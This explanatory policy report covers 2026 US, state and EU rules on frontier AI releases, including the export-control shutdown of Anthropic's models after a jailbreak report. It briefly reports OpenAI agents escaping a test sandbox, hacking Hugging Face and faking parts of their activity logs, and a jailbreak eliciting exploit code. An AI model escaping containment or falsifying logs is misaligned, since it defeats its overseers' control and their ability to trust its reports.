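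The case that most resembles federal approval is the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science policy office asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

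OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June, stating publicly that it had done so at the government's request. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the number of partners at 20. OpenAI sent officials the names of customers, and officials responded. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. OpenAI assessed the model as below "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. According to DW, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 more widely in the week after officials eased their restrictions on Anthropic's models.

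During the preview, officials were in effect deciding who could use a private company's product, which is tighter control than many licensing systems involve. A drug regulator, for example, approves a medicine for sale but does not review a list of patients.

It is less clear what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The company described its cooperation as voluntary and as the best route to a broad release within weeks, but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. None of these accounts mentions a legal order to OpenAI or an explicit threat.

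OpenAI had reasons to think that refusing would harm it. Earlier in June, Lutnick's department had used export controls against Anthropic, so Altman knew that it could turn a request into an order. Federal business may matter too. TechTarget questioned whether the review would really be voluntary for companies that sell to federal agencies or bid for government contracts, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form". Still, fear of an export order cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because a source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

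Anthropic's June release is evidence against the licensing claim. The company made Fable 5 public on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, and the government intervened only afterwards. If approval had been compulsory, Anthropic would have broken the law by releasing the model. Officials showed that they could withdraw a model that had needed no permission to launch.

The informal approach also lacks protections that licensing laws usually give companies, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that without these protections, officials could favour some companies and leave the others with no legal remedy. Several investors and executives told Axios they accepted the need for rules but objected to case-by-case decisions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but found it hard to build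 a business around a "moving target". In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) criticised the government for making deals without a clear standard or a public explanation.

OpenAI's explanation of the staged GPT-5.6 launch gives some support to both sides of the dispute over the May draft. Sacks had feared that a voluntary review would turn into licensing, while Frazier and Rozenshtein had feared that the government would improvise without one. OpenAI linked the staging to the June order, as Sacks might have predicted, but said it was necessary because the framework did not exist yet. A working framework might therefore make government requests for staged launches more predictable. It would not guarantee that they end after 30 days, because a developer has no way to enforce the limit.

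What OpenAI went through in June could reasonably be called licensing, but very few companies are treated that way. The framework does not cover developers of open-weight models or companies whose closed models are below the threshold. Even OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking the executive order. To stop the release, officials would have needed another law, such as the export controls they had just used against Anthropic.

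## How did the US government force two models off the market in June 2026?

The Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may go abroad. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the department told the company it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to either model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

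### From release to shutdown

Anthropic gave the US government a preview of the models before their public release and worked with it to reduce the risks, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. US officials also joined the testers who spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

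The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify software flaws. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

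The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that day, a Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that until further notice the company needed a licence to export the models to any country or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The export rules define people living in the United States as foreign persons unless they are citizens or permanent residents, so the licence requirement also covered some of Anthropic's own staff.

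The order didn't stop Americans from using the models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models worldwide. Its older models stayed online.

Anthropic's technical staff then met Commerce officials almost every day, Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order. On 23 June a customer, the litigation software startup Legion, which has employees in Canada, sued the government to overturn the order.

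Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June. According to *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain* (Reddie, 2026), a second letter let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. So the model with fewer safeguards came back first, but officials could choose who used it. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

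### How serious was the weakness?

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, previously known flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot AI, all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

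These were Anthropic's own tests, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in the Amazon report as not cutting-edge. The two sides may have been arguing about different things. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what the model had produced, while officials, according to CyberScoop, took it as a sign that more serious jailbreaks would soon follow. Only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so even a harmless demonstration would be worrying if it showed that those safeguards were easy to bypass.

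The public evidence on that point favours Anthropic. By 30 June nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, so it cannot dismiss the officials' broader worry.

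### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which the company says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5's filters blocked routine defensive work, and the settlement probably made that problem worse.

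The company also promised to give officials early access to any new model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It will tell them about serious jailbreaks, share its reports on misuse before publishing them, and provide computing power for government tests. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited a commitment to cooperate on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so such promises probably helped to end the controls.

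Lutnick's official reason for withdrawing them was an evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. But he also wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which is how a licensing authority would describe its work.

Companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it to cause harm, and how easily others could discover it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two.

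### How using a chatbot can count as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on civilian technology with possible military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its powers, and the Export Administration Regulations contain the detailed rules. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover almost everything in the United States and American products anywhere in the world. Most exports need no licence, though, and a company needs one only if another part of the rules requires it.

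Sending an item out of the United States by any means, including electronically, is an export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* also treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, an engineer in Ohio who shows controlled designs to a visiting foreign researcher is exporting them, because the researcher can take the knowledge home.

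BIS usually publishes its licence requirements, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a requirement immediately and without public comment. The Commerce Department has used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

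The June letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or certain other countries. Lutnick was concerned that foreign military spies could use the models. The other allows the department to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

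### Was the order lawful?

The government's weakest claim was that using a model amounts to receiving an export. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

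Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defence that access might effectively hand over the technology if foreign companies can train their own models on Fable's answers (distillation). It finds this unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use controlled equipment for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

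The order was also much broader than its stated reason. The military intelligence rule concerns only certain countries, but the letter applied to Canadians and Germans as well as Russians. Officials could reply that spies hide their nationality, so a ban on a few countries would be easy to evade. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern, but says a worldwide requirement on these grounds is unprecedented.

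The lawyer Brian Egan wrote *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* for Just Security on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. He noted that the government had not explained the threat or its legal basis for acting. He urged the department to say what would end the restrictions and whether other companies' models might face them. He also found it unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over its designation as a supply chain risk.

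Officials have only partly answered this question. The leaked letter revealed the legal basis. Kessler told the committee that the order rested on an "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He also expected more rules on releases, but no one at the hearing gave a test that a company could apply to its own model.

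It is hard to tell whether the order was retaliation against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it, and the government reportedly did not plan to impose similar controls on comparable models. Two weeks later, however, officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, so their concern extended beyond Anthropic. If Sacks's account is right, the government also made a request to Anthropic first and issued the order only after the company refused.

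Legion's lawsuit could have tested the government's arguments, but the company dropped it after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* describes the wider questions the case raised about government authority.

### The rule that Trump withdrew

The United States had previously had a published export rule for AI models, though only briefly. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, mainly to control the spread of advanced chips. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. This requirement would have applied to exports to any country, and BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of refusal, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. tightens controls on advanced computing chips and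 global AI diffusion* (2025). The rule also applied to certain closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology.

Companies had 120 days to comply. On 13 May 2025, about two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

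The Diffusion Rule would not have affected Fable 5's ordinary customers, who never received the weights. The June letter restricted use of the model itself. The administration had rejected a public rule on weights, then imposed a wider restriction in a private letter. The rule's computing threshold was a crude measure of danger, but developers could have read the rule before they released a model.

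### Weights that are already public

An order like this probably cannot restrict weights that a developer has already posted online. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology and software from the export rules once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough. An "is informed" letter can require a licence only for items that the rules cover. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the letter of 12 June would have had little or no legal force over them.

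The exemption may not protect every open-weight model. Some developers attach licences that limit how users can pass a model on, and BIS could argue that those weights do not qualify as published.

Commerce could also change the rule. The regulations already control some encryption software and certain files for making guns, even after someone has posted them online. A similar exception for dangerous models could make it illegal for Americans to export the weights, but it would not erase copies that other people already had.

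The law is less clear about weights that a developer has not yet published. The rules cover them like other technology in the United States, so Commerce could send a letter before the release. The developer might answer that publication is itself exempt. Older official guidance, reproduced in Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, supported that view by excluding technology "made public by the transaction in question". The current regulations no longer include this guidance, and their reference to software that "has been made available" could mean that the exemption starts only after publication. The government would need to establish that reading to stop an open release.

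### A recall power with limits

On the six-step scale from disclosure to recall, the June letter was formally a demand for approval, because Anthropic had to apply for a licence before serving foreigners. In practice it was a recall, since the models had already been on sale for three days and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. Anthropic did this because it could not separate its customers by nationality. A developer that had verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

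The episode shows that the US government has some binding power over AI releases. Anthropic faced criminal penalties and complied with an order it considered mistaken. But export law gives officials no general right to test a model before its launch, and they can block a release only if they learn of a problem in time. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the directive the "mandatory preclearance regime" that Trump's executive order had disclaimed. That description fits the weeks in which Anthropic had to satisfy officials before it could bring Fable 5 back, but not the original launch.

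Anthropic objected more to the process than to the government's power to block models. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair procedure. Officials have shown more interest in keeping the export controls they already have. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS can limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary review. In October, Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, also said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

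This threat can work even if its legal basis is weak. A lawsuit may take months, and a company whose main product is offline loses business every day, so it has a strong incentive to negotiate.

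## What do the California and New York laws require?

California and New York have laws written for frontier models. Both require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents, but neither lets an official delay or stop a release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law.

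### Which developers the laws cover

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In October, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the computing threshold.

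New York's final text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses the same two numbers. Under both laws, a frontier developer with less revenue must still publish basic facts about its model and report incidents, but the main penalty clauses mention only large developers.

### What a large developer must do

| Duty | California | New York | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
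| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | The same, with practices described "in detail" | Disclose |
| Deployment report | Publish it before or when users get a new or substantially modified model | The same | Disclose |
| Risks from internal use | Send the state a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Notify |
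| Critical safety incident | Tell the state within 15 days of discovering it | Tell the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened | Notify |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | The same | Notify |
| Identity and ownership | No duty | File a statement and renew it at least every two years | Notify |

The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, reviews that danger before a release, and protects unreleased weights. The company chooses these methods itself. Neither law sets a minimum level of safety or makes a developer submit its model to an outside test, so neither reaches the third step. The deployment report summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve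 as the report, and the company may black out trade secrets and security details.

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal gang closely directed a model like Mythos through a billion-dollar attack, the attack might therefore fall outside the definition.

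The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of weights or loss of control if either causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. A developer may not silence or punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer with no safety duties, for example,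 has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

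### Can either state stop a release?

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban by replacing the original article with one that closely resembles California's law. It also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

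A licence-like clause in the final text bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have filed an ownership statement and paid their share of the scheme's running costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not test results, and the law gives officials no grounds for rejecting a model as too dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day. The new office that runs the scheme, part of the state's financial services department, can write further rules on reporting and publication, but the law doesn't mention a power to approve models.

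A company can still bind itself through its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model above a certain level of danger, releasing one anyway breaks the law in both states. However, the company can rewrite the framework first, and it has 30 days after the change to publish the new version and its reasons. As the statutes are written, it could apparently drop a rule, release the model and explain the change afterwards.

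### A model like Mythos under both laws

Suppose that in 2027, when both laws are in force, a large developer repeats Anthropic's 2026 schedule and does some of its work in each state.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The New York law takes effect | Have its framework online and its ownership statement on file in New York |
| 24 February | Staff start using the model | Publish nothing, but include any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use in its next summary to each state |
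| 7 April | Selected partners start using the model to secure their software | Publish the deployment report by this date |
| 1 May | The company learns of a critical safety incident | Report it to New York by 4 May and to California by 16 May |
| 9 June | The public gets a new model | Publish another deployment report by this date |

The April report is due because both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, even if the public can't use it. The definition makes an exception for third parties whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under a definition like this one, the dispute over Anthropic's early partners would depend on whether they were mainly testing Mythos Preview or using it.

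The developer would not have to report the discovery of thousands of software flaws as an incident. The public would learn about the model by April, but would not see the confidential summaries or the incident report. Even if the risk assessment was unfavourable, the developer could release the model on 9 June as long as it summarised the result honestly and followed its own framework.

### Foreign open-weight developers

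Both laws treat publishing a model's weights as deployment, since the definition includes making a model available for "modification, copying". Neither exempts foreign companies, so a Chinese developer that meets both thresholds would have to file the same reports as Anthropic, at least for the models each law covers.

Alibaba easily meets the revenue test because of its retail business. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether younger companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI meet it. The computing test is harder to apply because developers often keep their totals private, and a capable model may fall well below the threshold. A common estimate of the operations used in the main stage of training is six times the number of weights the model uses for each token, times the number of training tokens. For a model that uses 50 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens, this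 gives 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Later training would add to that total.

A fixed threshold is therefore a poor way to catch developers who reproduce an older capability more cheaply. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions.

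If a foreign developer met both thresholds and ignored the law, the attorney general would have to sue the company, show that the court had authority over it, and collect the fine. New York's law covers any model "operating in whole or in part" in the state, which presumably includes a downloaded copy on a server in Manhattan, but this does not give a New York court authority over a company in Beijing. A fine might work against a company with assets or customers in the United States, but it would have little effect on one that only posts files online. Neither law lets officials order hosting sites to delete the files.

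State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, acknowledged to Mission Local that countless open models, many from overseas, are already available to download, and that "the genie is out of the bottle".

### The first year of SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broken into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the new law, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", although many people had expected the law to cover this kind of event.

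No one had died, and there was no sign of a billion dollars in damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The text is less clear, because it excludes only tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI was measuring hacking. The research nonprofit METR later found that the AI agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That could make the incident reportable if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, a phrase SB 53 does not define. Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August.

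The public cannot check which incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from public records requests, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out before the law took effect. The state will start publishing anonymised summaries of them in 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

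Outsiders have had more success checking the published documents. In May OpenAI issued a framework promising to give each new model a risk tier in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group alleges at least three violations. OpenAI says it is confident it complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its safety work. But the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess loss of control, so OpenAI's answer does not seem to address the complaint about that category.

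OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the highest level under its older policy, but released the model in September. Under SB 53, California could only check whether the company had completed the required paperwork and kept its promises.

California has apparently not fined anyone under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta has used older law instead. After the Hugging Face attack, he opened an investigation and issued a subpoena, according to CBS News, and a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit calls the company a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive, and asks a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta also accuses OpenAI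 of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. If he wins, the court could impose much more than SB 53's fines, perhaps including limits on how OpenAI develops and tests models. But such a lawsuit comes after the harm and may take years.

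### Is transparency enough?

The case for these laws starts from uncertainty about how to regulate AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, warns that rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to collect the evidence needed for better rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

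Transparency also adds little burden for the companies concerned, because SB 53 mostly turns their existing voluntary promises into legal duties. The Midas Project's complaint shows some of the benefit of transparency, since the group could compare OpenAI's releases with a framework the law required OpenAI to publish.

Critics reply that a company can choose easy promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, said it "does a little, not enough". In 2024 he had vetoed a stronger bill by Wiener, SB 1047, which would have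 required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, an objection that also applies to SB 53.

The critics are right about verification, because SB 53 provides for no audits or inspections, whereas Singer and colleagues describe an approach in which governments check what companies tell them. The study itself says California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller reports of serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that even OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack.

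The argument for collecting evidence first is also weaker for open-weight models, because a report published the same day as the weights comes too late to stop them from spreading.

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the bill as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been. A draft bill in Congress would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

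## What does the EU AI Act require, and does it cover open-weight models?

The EU's AI Act covers open-weight models, and the most powerful of them are not exempt from its safety duties. Developers of these powerful models must notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from attack. They do not need the Commission's approval before a release. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and request that they withdraw a model, but by early December it had apparently used nothing stronger than requests for information.

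### Which models face the strictest rules

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and makes it available in the EU. The heaviest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". Such a risk comes from the abilities of the most capable models, could seriously harm public health, safety, security, rights or society, and could spread widely as other companies build on the model. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, notes that the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) mention offensive cyber capabilities. CMS saw little doubt that Claude Mythos Preview would qualify as a model with systemic risk.

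Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, and there is no revenue test. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. A model that uses 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in its main stage of training is far below the American threshold, but later training could push it over the European one.

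The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on the model's capabilities. This power could cover models that reproduce an older capability with less computing power, which a fixed computing threshold tends to miss. But officials have to learn about the model first, and that may happen only after its release.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Companies can usually tell in advance that they will meet the threshold because they plan large training runs and reserve computing power beforehand, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The Commission may therefore learn about a model before its training has finished. The provider can argue in the notification that its model does not pose a systemic risk. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission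 can classify the model itself, and a scientific panel can alert officials to models they have missed, according to a recital reproduced by Hannes Snellman.

### The four safety duties and the Code of Practice

The provider of a model with systemic risk has four extra duties under *Article 55*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave
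- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible fixes, to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Article 55 does not specify which tests a company must run or how much risk is too much. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. According to CMS, a company that signs the Code must complete a full risk assessment and mitigation process two weeks before placing a model on the EU market. It may go ahead only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable and will stay so after release.

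This comes closer to a condition for release than anything in the California or New York laws. But the company itself decides, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do under their own safety policies. The main difference is that a regulator can now examine how the company decided.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires each signatory to assign four roles within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and describe in its safety framework how it has allocated these responsibilities.

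Most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign any of it.

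A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the four duties and must show the Commission that it meets them in some other adequate way. Signing does not guarantee that a company is complying, because the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Official European technical standards would create one, once they exist.

### What the open-source exemption covers

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets the basic duties for all general-purpose models and exempts some open-source models from two of them. A model qualifies for the exemption only if its developer publishes the weights and information on its architecture and use, and its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. Models whose licences restrict some uses or users, as Meta's Llama licences do, may not qualify.

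| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents ready for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give technical information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
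| Publish a summary of the training material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission and carry out the four safety duties | No | No | Yes |

The exemption removes paperwork for less powerful models. It ends when a model counts as having systemic risk, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the extra duties then apply to open-source models too.

### Testing the Act on a Chinese open-weight model

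Suppose a company in China trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, then posts the weights online under a permissive licence. The company is the provider. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, this applies wherever the developer is based, as long as it places the model on the EU market.

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. Free supply counts, and the Act's recitals list direct download as one way to place a model on the market. Posting the weights on a website that Europeans can use would therefore normally be enough. If the company's licence barred EU use, the Commission's guidelines suggest that a business building the model into a European product could become the provider instead. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields expects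 the Commission to base its enforcement on them (*EU AI Act unpacked #27*, 2025).

The Chinese company should have notified the Commission when it learned that the training run would cross the threshold. It should also have appointed an EU representative, evaluated the model and reduced the risks before posting the weights. These duties apply early enough to influence a release, but the Act does not require companies to wait for official approval, and a company that ignores its duties can still post the weights.

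Once people have downloaded a model, the Commission could still request a recall, but this would not affect their copies. The Commission can request recalls only from providers, so it could not use this power to order a hosting site to remove the files. According to the Act's preamble, compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" after an open-source release.

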